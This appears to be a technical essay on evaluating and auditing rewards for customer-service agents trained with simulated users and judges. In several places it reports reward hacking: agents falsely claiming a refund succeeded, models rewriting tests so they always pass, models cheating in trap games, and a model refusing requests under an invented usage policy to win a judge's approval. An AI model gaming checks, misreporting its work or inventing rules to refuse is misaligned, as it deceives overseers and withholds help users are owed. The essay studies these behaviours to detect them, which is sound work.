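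Natural-language assertions reintroduce a judge's verdict into a state-based reward, which then depends on how the judge's decisions are combined. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent security, the judge assesses each expected outcome separately, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it met them all. If a judge correctly confirms each of four outcomes 95% of the time, with independent errors, it passes only about 81% of the episodes that met all four (0.95⁴). *OfficePrism* averages the decisions instead. One misjudged outcome then lowers the reward less, but an agent that did everything except the refund would still receive 0.75.

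Both *OfficePrism* and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) report separate results for the database and the actions. A developer should do the same during training, because a combined reward of 0.7 doesn't show which component was missing.

### A customer-friendly loophole that counted as failure

Zhao and colleagues say the instructions in τ-bench are written so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. But Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, found unanticipated outcomes in the airline tasks.

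In these tasks, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the agent passes the check only if it refuses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the model's reasoning about one such request. The policy allowed basic economy passengers to change cabin and passengers in other cabins to change flights, so the model proposed to upgrade the booking and then change the flight. In other conversations, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The benchmark marked these solutions as failures.

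Anthropic's two accounts of this behaviour differ in emphasis. The announcement calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that similar cleverness could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card, a longer report on the model's tests, describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions and advises against using the airline tasks to compare models. The model stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a modification.

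Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks and submitted it to the benchmark's authors.

| Agent | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

A footnote in the system card gives 67.9% for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, which doesn't change the overall pattern. The corrections also fixed other problems in the set-up and scoring, so the 17.7-point rise doesn't measure the effect of the loopholes alone. Anthropic had an interest in a higher score. But the table shows that errors in a state check don't affect all agents equally, since two models that tied on the original tasks were about ten points apart on the corrected ones.

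The simulated user's verdict wouldn't settle whether the loophole is acceptable. One of the customers, who wanted to travel after a death in the family, would probably approve of a changed flight, but would also approve of a false claim that the flight had changed. The false claim would pass the state check too, because the expected database is the unchanged one, so the gated rule would give 1 to the lie and 0 to the loophole. A privileged judge could check whether the flight had changed, but it could not tell from the written policy whether the airline would accept the upgrade route. The developer has to ask the airline, then rewrite the policy or add the new outcome to the accepted list. Until then, these tasks are best left out of training, because rewarding the route could teach an agent to look for loopholes, and penalising it could teach an agent to withhold help that the rules allow.

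### Tasks without a database

Many services have no test database, partly because building one takes so much work. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, whose engine and benchmark took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months. Their own method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation (the PayPal system described earlier), uses language models to simulate the tools, track the records and judge the result.

The developer first writes down the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the initial records, the expected final records and the expected behaviour of the agent. After each tool call, the model that tracks the records updates a record only if the tool's output shows that the call succeeded. For the second kettle attempt, this model should record the exchange but no refund, because the refund call returned an error.

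Chuang and colleagues report that another language-model judge found made-up information from the simulated tools in 1.33% of episodes and from the simulated user in 0.67%. These low rates depended on detailed task descriptions and a strong tracker. Removing facts from the descriptions raised both rates, and using GPT-4o as the tracker raised the tools' rate to 3.61%. Human reviewers found the tracker 92% accurate, but they checked only 50 state changes, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%.

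Chuang and colleagues also claim that people and the judges agree in more than 90% of cases. Their appendix gives 94.7% for each of the two kinds of made-up information but only 82.7% for whether the agent completed the task, the figure that matters for a reward. The average of the three is 90.7%, which may be the source of the claim. The appendix describes the 82.7% as the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the judge all agreed, but no whole number of conversations out of 50 gives that percentage. Averaging agreement over the three pairs of raters would give it (124 of 150 comparisons). Either way, the figure includes disagreements between the two experts, so it doesn't isolate the judge's errors.

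Replacing the original judge with Gemini-2.5-Pro lowered the success rates of five agents by 5.5 to 11.9 points but did not change their order. A real database check would give the same result whichever model ran the simulation.

An inferred state therefore shares several weaknesses with an ordinary verdict. The agent's wording can sway the simulated tools as well as the judge, and a single model used in all three roles may make the same mistake in each. The method is still better than asking the customer, because the tracker reads the tool results and the judge has a written target. But a developer should treat a passing result as another model's verdict, and test it before giving it the weight of s in the gated rule.

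Simulated tools may be good enough for other parts of training. *IACM-RL* (2026) compared two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned on examples with simulated tool results and the other on examples with real ones. The two copies performed similarly on τ²-bench. Both were trained on fixed examples, so neither could learn by trial and error which requests make a simulated tool falsely report success.

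Some evidence also suggests that a model can replace a programmed check in reinforcement learning. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents that operate ordinary computer programs and reports that agents rewarded by its judge succeeded on test tasks at least as often as agents rewarded by the built-in rules. For one presentation program, adding a score for individual steps raised the success rate from 33.6% to 38.8%. The judge examined screenshots, which come from the program rather than from the agent's description of its work. A judge that reads only a customer-service transcript has no comparable evidence to examine.

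### What training runs with combined rewards show

The training systems closest to the gated rule all leave out the simulated user's opinion on whether the task succeeded.

| Training system | State or result | Other parts of the reward | Does the conversing user judge success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Distance from the target database | Penalty for breaking a rule | No, it only ends the conversation |
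| Arora and colleagues | Final state compared with reference answers | Claims, side effects, efficiency and model judges | No |
| Chuang and colleagues | Inferred final records | Expected behaviour of the agent | No, a separate judge does |
| Sun and colleagues | Known answer to the task | The user's effort and preferences | No |

Zeng and colleagues give partial credit by counting the rows that differ between the current database and the target. If D₀ is the count at the start and Dₜ the count after step t, progress is approximately

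Pₜ = 1 − min(Dₜ, D₀) / D₀

The reward for a step is the increase in P, or a fixed penalty if the agent tries something the rules forbid. The database enforces these rules by rejecting forbidden changes. Suppose the kettle exchange replaces one row of the order table, which counts as two differences (the old row and the new one), and the refund adds a row elsewhere. D₀ is then 3, a successful exchange earns 0.67 and a successful refund earns 0.33. An agent that exchanges the kettle but lies about the refund ends with 0.67, the same as one that exchanges the kettle and admits the refund failed.

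A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on verified examples and then trained with this kind of reward reached 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7%. So a simulated user can be useful in training without judging anything, at least where the database covers most of the task. The result doesn't show how honestly the trained agent reports its failures.

Arora and colleagues come closest to the gated rule with a penalty, because they check both the final state and whether the agent's factual claims match the tool results. They don't report a training run that compares the reward with and without these checks. Sun and colleagues did compare rewards with and without the user's ratings, but those ratings were about effort and style.

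None of these experiments isolates what a simulated user's verdict on success adds to a state check. To measure this, a developer could train three copies of an agent, one with s alone, one with the gated rule, and one with the gated rule plus the penalty. The developer could then test them on the same new tasks, including some where tools fail and some the agent should refuse. If the copy trained with the gated rule alone completed as many tasks as the copy trained with s alone but made more false claims, the verdict would have done harm that the success rate didn't show.

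## Comparing the verdicts with those of people

A database check can show whether a verdict fits the records, but not whether a simulated customer resembles the people the agent will serve. To find that out, a developer has to bring in people and keep three questions apart:

- Do simulated users converse as people do?
- Given the same conversation, do they reach the same verdict as people?
- Does either verdict match what happened?

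A simulated user's verdicts can match people's even when its messages don't, and matching verdicts can still be wrong. A simulated kettle customer might write longer and politer messages than any person and still approve the same conversations as people would. If people believe the agent's false claim about the refund, a simulated user that copies their judgement perfectly will believe it too. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, two model judges matched the human panel's satisfaction ratings about as well as panel members matched each other, but satisfaction did not indicate whether the task had succeeded.

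*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that a simulated user can sound natural while approving a broken result. None of the three test suites in that paper detected a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback, even though this bias changed the agents' scores and rankings.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations on which two raters give the same verdict, but it is misleading when most tasks succeed. If an agent completes 90% of its tasks, a simulated user that approves everything agrees with perfectly accurate people 90% of the time, although its false-approval rate is 100%.

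Cohen's kappa corrects for chance with the same formula as the similarity score from Goel and colleagues, but takes the expected agreement from how often each rater says yes. A kappa of 0 again means no more agreement than chance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, contains a useful example. They paid people to play customers and used GPT-5 to screen out anyone who hadn't done so properly. One of the researchers independently labelled 51 conversations to test the screening:

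| | Researcher: fail | Researcher: pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: fail | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5: pass | 2 | 34 |

The two agreed on 43 of the 51 conversations, or 84.3%. The agreement expected by chance is (36/51 × 40/51) + (15/51 × 11/51) = 61.7%, so kappa is (0.843 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617), or about 0.59. If GPT-5 had passed every conversation, agreement would have been 78.4% and kappa would have been 0.

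Kappa still depends on how often the agent succeeds. For example, the simulated user from the first section approves 90% of completed tasks and 40% of failed ones. If the agent completes 20% of its tasks, the simulated user's raw agreement with people who always judge correctly is 66%, and kappa is 0.32. If the agent completes 80%, agreement rises to 84% and kappa to 0.50, although the simulated user hasn't changed. A developer should therefore report the approval rates for completed and failed tasks as well as kappa.

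People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a model can be expected to match them. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people labelled chatbot conversations as completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on 62% of labels, with a kappa of only 0.25. A language model agreed with the first person on 52% of labels, but with a slightly higher kappa of 0.29. The two people mostly disagreed about conversations with no real task, such as a user just saying "Hi", so a clearer definition might have resolved much of the disagreement.

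How ties are treated can also distort agreement rates. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people judging which of two dialogues would satisfy a user more called 22% of comparisons a tie, while the two model judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4%. Without the ties, the models agreed with people more often (76.3%) than people agreed with each other (65.1%).

For ratings on a scale, the mean absolute error is the average distance between two raters' scores. It doesn't show the direction of the error. A simulated user that rates half of all conversations one point too high and the other half one point too low has a mean absolute error of 1 but a mean difference of 0.

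The third measure compares success rates separately for tasks of different difficulty. Studies of simulated users call it expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over difficulty groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate with simulated users − success rate with people|

Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with people, but 80% and 40% with simulated users. If half the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 60% in both cases, but the ECE is 0.10. The published studies determine success with a state check, so their ECE reflects how the simulated user's behaviour changes the outcome, not how the simulated user judges it. Applying the formula to approval rates for the same conversations would measure the difference in judgement.

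### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people attempted each task, for a total of 495 conversations. They read the customer's instructions, talked to an agent built on GPT-5.2, and typed a stop command when they thought the task had finished. Zhou and colleagues also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

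The simulated customers were wordier and more cooperative than people. GPT-4o, for example, compared with people as follows:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a change of plan | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.

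The agent passed the state check in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators produced a higher rate, up to 77.8%. The four models fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human produced lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following. An agent trained only with the easier simulated customers would get little practice with the short, incomplete messages that people send.

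Asking the simulator to be more realistic did not solve the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that were uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29.

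Training a simulator may work better. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.069 on τ-bench for a trained simulator with 9 billion parameters, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. In the Carnegie Mellon study, one group of people differed from another by 0.081. If both papers calculated ECE the same way, the trained simulator may already reproduce human success rates about as well as a second group of people would, but these figures don't measure how well its verdicts match people's.

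To compare judgements, Zhou and colleagues gave people a survey after each conversation. The question about success had five possible answers:

- no, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained
- no, the task failed
- partially
- yes
- fully, exceeding expectations

GPT-5.1 answered the same survey as people about the same conversations. It rated the experience much too highly, scoring the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, on a three-option scale, and overestimating people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points. Its average rating for task completion, however, was 0.15 points lower than people's.

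This is some evidence that a model's bias about satisfaction doesn't have to carry over to its verdict on success. But the average difference could be −0.15 even with many false approvals, if the model also rejects enough completed tasks. The figure also depends on the number assigned to a correct refusal, which doesn't fit naturally on a scale from failure to success.

The study gives each simulator one index, the average of four scores for behaviour, one for calibration and one for agreement with people's ratings. The index isn't a good guide for choosing a judge, because most of those scores are for behaviour. Of the 31 models, Claude 3 Haiku had the ratings closest to people's but the communication style furthest from theirs.

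The screening may also have made people look more like models. GPT-5 kept only conversations it rated satisfactory, based partly on whether the survey answers matched the conversation. It could therefore have removed people who honestly judged a conversation differently than a language model would.

### When people disagree with the database check

Zhou and colleagues also compared people's verdicts with τ-bench's reward. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.168.

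People therefore approved at most 67% of the conversations that passed the check and a slightly higher share of those that failed it. If the check were always right, a reward based on people's verdicts would not favour completing the task.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check fails to capture what people regard as success. The numbers alone don't establish this, because the participants could be wrong too. They couldn't see the final database or the end state the check required. The interface showed them the agent's tool calls, which a real customer wouldn't see, but to spot a failure they would have needed to read the calls carefully and know which changes were necessary. A participant who trusted the agent's closing message could easily have approved a failed refund.

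The check also has known faults, such as rejecting acceptable alternatives. In those cases, a person who approved the conversation would be right.

A third possibility is that the person asked for something other than what the instructions said. Suppose a participant playing the kettle customer forgets the refund and asks only for an exchange. The agent makes the exchange, the participant is satisfied, and the check gives 0 because 25 dollars are missing. Both verdicts are correct, because the participant is judging the request they made and the check is based on the one in the instructions. Another τ-bench study, by Seshadri and colleagues, suggests that this may be common. They examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone for 24.5%. Their agent and participants were different, so these percentages can't be applied directly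 to the 70.6%.

Some of the 33% may not be disagreements. When people said that a policy had prevented the agent from completing the task, the check gave a reward of 1 in 81% of cases. If the 33% includes those answers, the person's answer and the reward may both indicate that the agent was right to refuse.

To distinguish between the explanations for the approved failures, a researcher would need the conversation, the tool log, the final database and the shop's rules. The researcher should also show participants the records after their first verdict and ask for a second one. A reviewer who knows the rules could then compare the outcome with the original instructions.

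| Did the participant ask for what the instructions said? | Verdict after seeing the records | Did the outcome meet the original goal? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Changes to failure | No | The participant was mistaken |
| Yes | Remains success | Yes | The check was wrong |
| Yes | Remains success | No | The participant accepted less than the goal |
| No | Remains success | No | The agent fulfilled a different request |

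A high count in the first row would be a reason not to use people's unaided verdicts as the standard for a simulated user, while a high count in the second row would be a reason to repair the check.

### Differences between groups of people

A simulator can match the average customer and still be a poor substitute for some customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person worked with a GPT-4o agent on four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty, and the benchmark's check determined success.

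The choice of simulator affected the results even before any people were involved. With the same agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The next table compares results with people to those with GPT-4o as the customer. The calibration error is the ECE in percentage points.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
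|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the lower figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences between countries were not significant.

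The calibration errors probably overstate the gap between people and simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by running the agent on it five times with a simulated customer. On the tasks the agent failed all five times, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. But an agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time with simulated customers has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of failing five runs in a row, so some of these tasks may have been easier than they seemed. Misjudged difficulty can't explain the difference in success rates between dialects, because both groups drew from the same tasks.

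The study measured what happened when people talked to the agent, not how those people judged success, so it doesn't show whether simulated users judge success as speakers of different dialects would. It does show that an average success rate can hide customers whom the agent serves badly. Training with a simulated customer who never writes as they do would do little to improve how the agent serves them.

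Conversations with simulated users and with people can also have similar success rates but fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures with simulated users, twice the share with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore checks whether simulated and human conversations fail in the same way. On τ²-bench, a Llama simulator with no information about individual users came closest to people's 61% success rate. The paper's method, which adds such information, best reproduced particular kinds of failure when GPT or Gemini played the user.

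Simulated users may match people more closely when their role is narrower. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a person or a model carries out an assistant's instructions. Assistants had similar pass rates with prompted models and with three human participants. Someone following instructions has fewer ways to differ from a model than a customer who decides what to reveal and when to leave.

### What user profiles add

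*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether descriptions of individual users make simulations more reliable. The study collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents. People rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users, and a separate GPT-4o call rated the simulated conversations.

Adding a profile of the user raised Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The best profile for maths described only how the user interacts, such as how often they ask for clarification. The best profile for documents also included the user's background knowledge, preferences and writing style.

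The results also make it possible to roughly separate errors in conversing from errors in judging. When GPT-4o rated human conversations, its ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. When it rated simulated conversations, the correlation fell to 0.77 and 0.70, even with the best profiles. For documents in particular, much of the remaining error seems to come from how the simulated user converses.

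Dou and colleagues calculated these correlations from 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the correlations don't apply to single conversations. They also extracted the profiles from the conversations they were trying to reproduce, so a profile written before a new customer arrives would probably help less.

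In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 12 of these pairs (35.3%), one person reached the correct answer and the other didn't. A simulator can't match both people in such a pair, so a developer should compare it with a range of human outcomes for each task.

### Training against different simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant that people use. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. One simulated user followed instructions to play a user, and another had first been trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

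Two other language models, not the simulated users, read the user's goal and the whole conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward for every copy. The experiment therefore tests the effect of realistic conversation with the judges held fixed. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 on new goals.

| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the user trained on real messages |
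|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the user that learned from real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements with two of the assistants side by side. Participants chose the better response in each of at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, with a 95% interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the other trained one.

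Suh and colleagues attribute the first result to the role-playing user's unrealistic behaviour, but the judges may also have contributed to it. Even with the realistic simulated user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 12 points higher than it had before training, yet people saw no overall improvement. The judges may have given high scores for qualities that people didn't value, or the writing tasks may have differed too much from the training conversations.

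Using a larger model for the role-playing user did not produce a significantly better assistant, but size did help when the simulated user was trained on real messages. On a benchmark based on real requests, assistants trained with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of this user met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively.

This is the most direct evidence that conversational realism carries over to people after training. But the assistants had no tools, and participants chose the response they preferred without judging whether a task had succeeded. A simulated customer trained this way might still judge a refund request successful when no refund was issued.

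### A protocol for a human comparison

For an agent that uses tools, a developer needs two groups of people. The first group plays customers or judges from a customer's point of view, and its members should reflect the range of dialects, ages and experience among the agent's real users. The second group reviews the records and should know the shop's rules. Nobody should belong to both groups.

| | Customers | Reviewers |
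|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the first verdict | The goal, the messages and anything else the simulated user saw | The goal, messages, rules, tool log and final database |
| Question | Did the agent do what the customer wanted? | Which parts of the goal did the agent complete, and was each refusal correct? |
| Hidden from them | Tool log, check result and all other verdicts | Check result and all other verdicts |
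| Next step | See an account page and answer again | Decide whether the check accepts the right outcomes |

Some customers should hold their own conversations with the agent, and others should judge conversations held by the simulated user. The simulated user should judge both sets of conversations. The developer can then compare how people and models converse, and separately how they judge the same conversation. Satisfaction ratings should come after the verdict, in a separate question.

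The set should also include conversations with known outcomes, worded in different ways. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested its language-model judge this way on factual questions. The reference answers scored 0.995 out of 1, but assistants that had seen those answers and used their own words scored about 0.62. A similar test could show whether a simulated customer rejects a completed refund because of how the agent reports it.

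The number of conversations needed depends mainly on how many failures they include, because a false approval can occur only when the agent has failed. If the simulated user approves 20 of 100 failed episodes, the 95% interval for its false-approval rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If it approves 50 of 250, the interval narrows to about 15% to 25%. An agent that fails 20% of the time would need about 1,250 conversations to produce 250 failures. Spreading these conversations over many tasks is better than repeating a few, because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason.

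The reviewers can read a sample of the episodes, but they have to correct for how it was drawn. Suppose the simulated user approves 700 of 1,000 episodes. The reviewers read 150 approved and 150 rejected ones, and find that 30 of the approved and 120 of the rejected had failed. Scaling up to the full 1,000 gives 140 approved failures and 240 rejected ones, so the false-approval rate, the share of failed episodes that were approved, is 140 / 380, or about 37%. The uncorrected sample counts would give 30 / 150, or 20%, which is too low because rejected episodes make up half the sample but only 30% of the total.

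At least two reviewers should judge each sampled conversation independently, and the developer should calculate kappa before the reviewers discuss their verdicts. If they disagree, each should name the log entry or rule behind the decision, and a third reviewer can settle the case. Reviewers must be allowed to answer "cannot tell", for example when a payment is still pending.

Three people should judge each conversation as customers, and the developer should keep all three verdicts rather than take a majority vote, which would hide real differences between customers. A majority vote also can't establish whether the refund went through, since all three may have believed the same false claim. If a customer and a reviewer disagree, the customer's second verdict, given after seeing the account page, helps show whether the customer lacked information or applied a different standard of success.

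## Auditing the reward while training runs

Comparing the simulated user's verdicts with human judgments tests them only on the conversations the agent was having at the time. Training then moves the agent towards behaviour that the simulated user wrongly approves, so the false-approval rate can rise even if the simulated user stays the same. In the earlier refund calculation, the rate rose from 10% to 95% when the agent went from reporting honestly to always claiming success.

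A test before training may not reveal this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the judges without reasoning misled the models they trained, even though before training they had agreed with the gold-standard judge nearly as well as the reasoning judges had. The developer therefore has to keep measuring the error rates on new episodes throughout training.

### Plant tasks that cannot succeed

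The easiest failures to audit are those the developer has planted, because nobody has to work out whether the task succeeded. In one kind of planted task, a tool fails silently. For example, a refund call returns "request received" but credits nothing. A careful agent would look up the payment before answering. If the simulated user declares success, that is a false approval. The tool shouldn't return "refund completed", because an agent that repeated this would be honestly reporting what it had read.

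In the other kind, the goal is impossible. For example, the customer might want 25 dollars back on an order that the shop has already refunded in full. The agent should explain why it can't make the refund, so the audit should count an approval as false only if the agent claimed to have made the refund or never gave that explanation.

Similar tests exist for coding agents and games. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark on which any pass is evidence of cheating, and reports that leading models cheated up to 76% of the time on its realistic variants. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the solution, in 21 text games and had a program record whenever a model used one. Models cheated in 17.2% of runs, averaged over 12 models and four kinds of shortcut.

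Roth and colleagues' results offer some guidance on designing planted tasks. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10%, so testing with one kind of trap can miss a model that cheats when given another. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Some first cheated only after several games in one continuous context, which short tests would have missed. But they tested whether finished models would take shortcuts, not how they handled failing tools, so the rates don't predict how often a refund agent would make false claims.

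Planted tasks should use the same products and kinds of customer as ordinary ones, and their results should never enter the reward. Otherwise the agent could learn to be honest only where it recognises a test. Planted tasks also make audits easier to compare, because they fail at every audit, while the failures in ordinary episodes change as the agent improves. If the simulated user approves more planted tasks than before, the rise must come from how the conversations went.

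### Keep a state check and another user out of the reward

The developer should also reserve one state check and one simulated user from a different model family. The developer shouldn't use their results to set the reward, choose which episodes to keep or choose which version of the agent to release. Even choosing the version that scores best out of fifty on a reserved check would favour one that happens to exploit that check. If the reward includes a state check, the reserved one should use different evidence, such as the payment record instead of the order table.

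*Countdown-Code* shows how a reserved check can reveal cheating that the training reward misses. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the test file. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate program, which Khalifa and colleagues kept out of training, checks the expression against the original puzzle. In the most striking runs, the training reward climbed while the share of puzzles actually solved collapsed. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, mostly by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

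The reserved user should hold its own conversations with the current agent, which is how Zeng and colleagues found that their agent was overfitting to its training simulator.

A reserved language model can't replace the state check, because judges share errors and an agent may learn to exploit one that they all make. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy that forbade them, and then declare its own refusal appropriate. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores, although it had taken no direct part in rewarding the model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on a public benchmark, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A refund agent could invent a shop rule in the same way, but a state check that requires a 25 dollar credit would still fail the episode.

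### Have people read a sample of approvals

Planted tasks contain only the failures the developer thought of. To find other failures, people who know the shop's rules should read a random sample of recent approvals alongside the records, as the reviewers do in the human comparison.

Suppose the readers check 300 approvals and find no failures. If 1% of all approvals were failures, the probability of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The readers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among approvals is at most about 1%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of approvals read.

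| Approvals read, with no failures found | Upper bound on the failure rate among approvals |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound assumes that readers notice every failure. If they miss 30% of failures, the bound for 300 approvals rises to about 1.4%. The bound also doesn't limit the false-approval rate. If a strong agent fails in 25 of 1,000 conversations, and the simulated user approves 10 of those failures along with every completed task, about 1% of approvals are failures but the false-approval rate is 40%.

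Even 1% may be too high if the developer plans to reuse approved episodes as training examples. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 puzzle solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of those solutions passed by cheating. Several models that hadn't learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone learned to after this fine-tuning, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model above. Llama-3.1-8B didn't, so the effect depends on the model. Ruling out a rate of 1.2% takes only about 250 clean approvals, but the experiment doesn't establish that any lower rate would be safe.

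Repeated audits can also reveal a trend. Suppose readers find 12 failures in 200 approvals at one audit and 30 in 200 at the next. The rate has risen from 6% to 15%, a difference of 9 points. Its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.03

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points, so the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 3 to 15 points. With samples of 50, a rise from 3 failures to 8 would be about as large, but its interval would run from −2 to 22 points, so the developer couldn't rule out chance.

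This kind of rise is especially worrying if the agent's success rate on the reserved check is steady or improving. Fewer failures overall should mean fewer among the approvals, so the verdict must now distinguish failures from successes less reliably.

### Plot the two scores and decide when to stop

The verdict and the reserved state check belong on the same graph. The invented data below come from 1,000 new episodes at each audit.

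| Training step | Approved | Passed the reserved check | Gap (points) | Approved but failed the check | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% | 8 | 11% | 19% |
| 100 | 62% | 55% | 7 | 10% | 22% |
| 200 | 71% | 62% | 9 | 12% | 32% |
| 300 | 80% | 63% | 17 | 20% | 54% |
| 400 | 88% | 58% | 30 | 32% | 76% |

Before training starts, the developer should write down the gap at which it will stop. Otherwise, a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away each warning. One possible rule is to stop when the low end of the 95% interval for the gap's growth since the start exceeds 5 points. At step 300 the gap has grown by 9 points, with an interval of about 5.4 to 12.6, so training stops there. Without the rule, it would have continued to step 400, where the agent completes fewer tasks than it did at step 200.

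The gap is slow to change because the agent is also failing less often. By step 200, the gap has barely moved, but the false-approval rate has risen by about 13 points (interval 7 to 18). The rate can rise without anything being wrong if the agent has stopped making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones remain. A rise in the false-approval rate is therefore a good reason to have people read more episodes immediately, and a growing gap is a reason to stop training.

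Some alarms will also occur by chance. If each of 20 independent audits has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Before abandoning the run, the developer can pause training, repeat the measurement on new episodes and read the disagreements. Sometimes the developer will find that the agent has reached an acceptable outcome that the check doesn't list.

### Use a free signal between full audits

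Reading conversations takes time, so Bodhwani and colleagues used existing logs to record whether each conversation had completed or been cut off, a signal that developers could monitor at no extra cost. Across their 12 configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this signal correlated at 0.87 with task success, slightly higher than the 0.80 for the judge that had the records.

Most of that success came from the four weakened configurations, whose limits cut conversations short. In the larger comparison of 25 agents, the signal caught every truncated episode, but these made up only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures. The rest ended normally, as the second kettle attempt does. The signal's correlation with task success fell to 0.51, compared with 0.94 for the judge. The signal is worth checking after every change because it can reveal an agent that has begun to stall or crash, but it gives almost no information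 about false claims.

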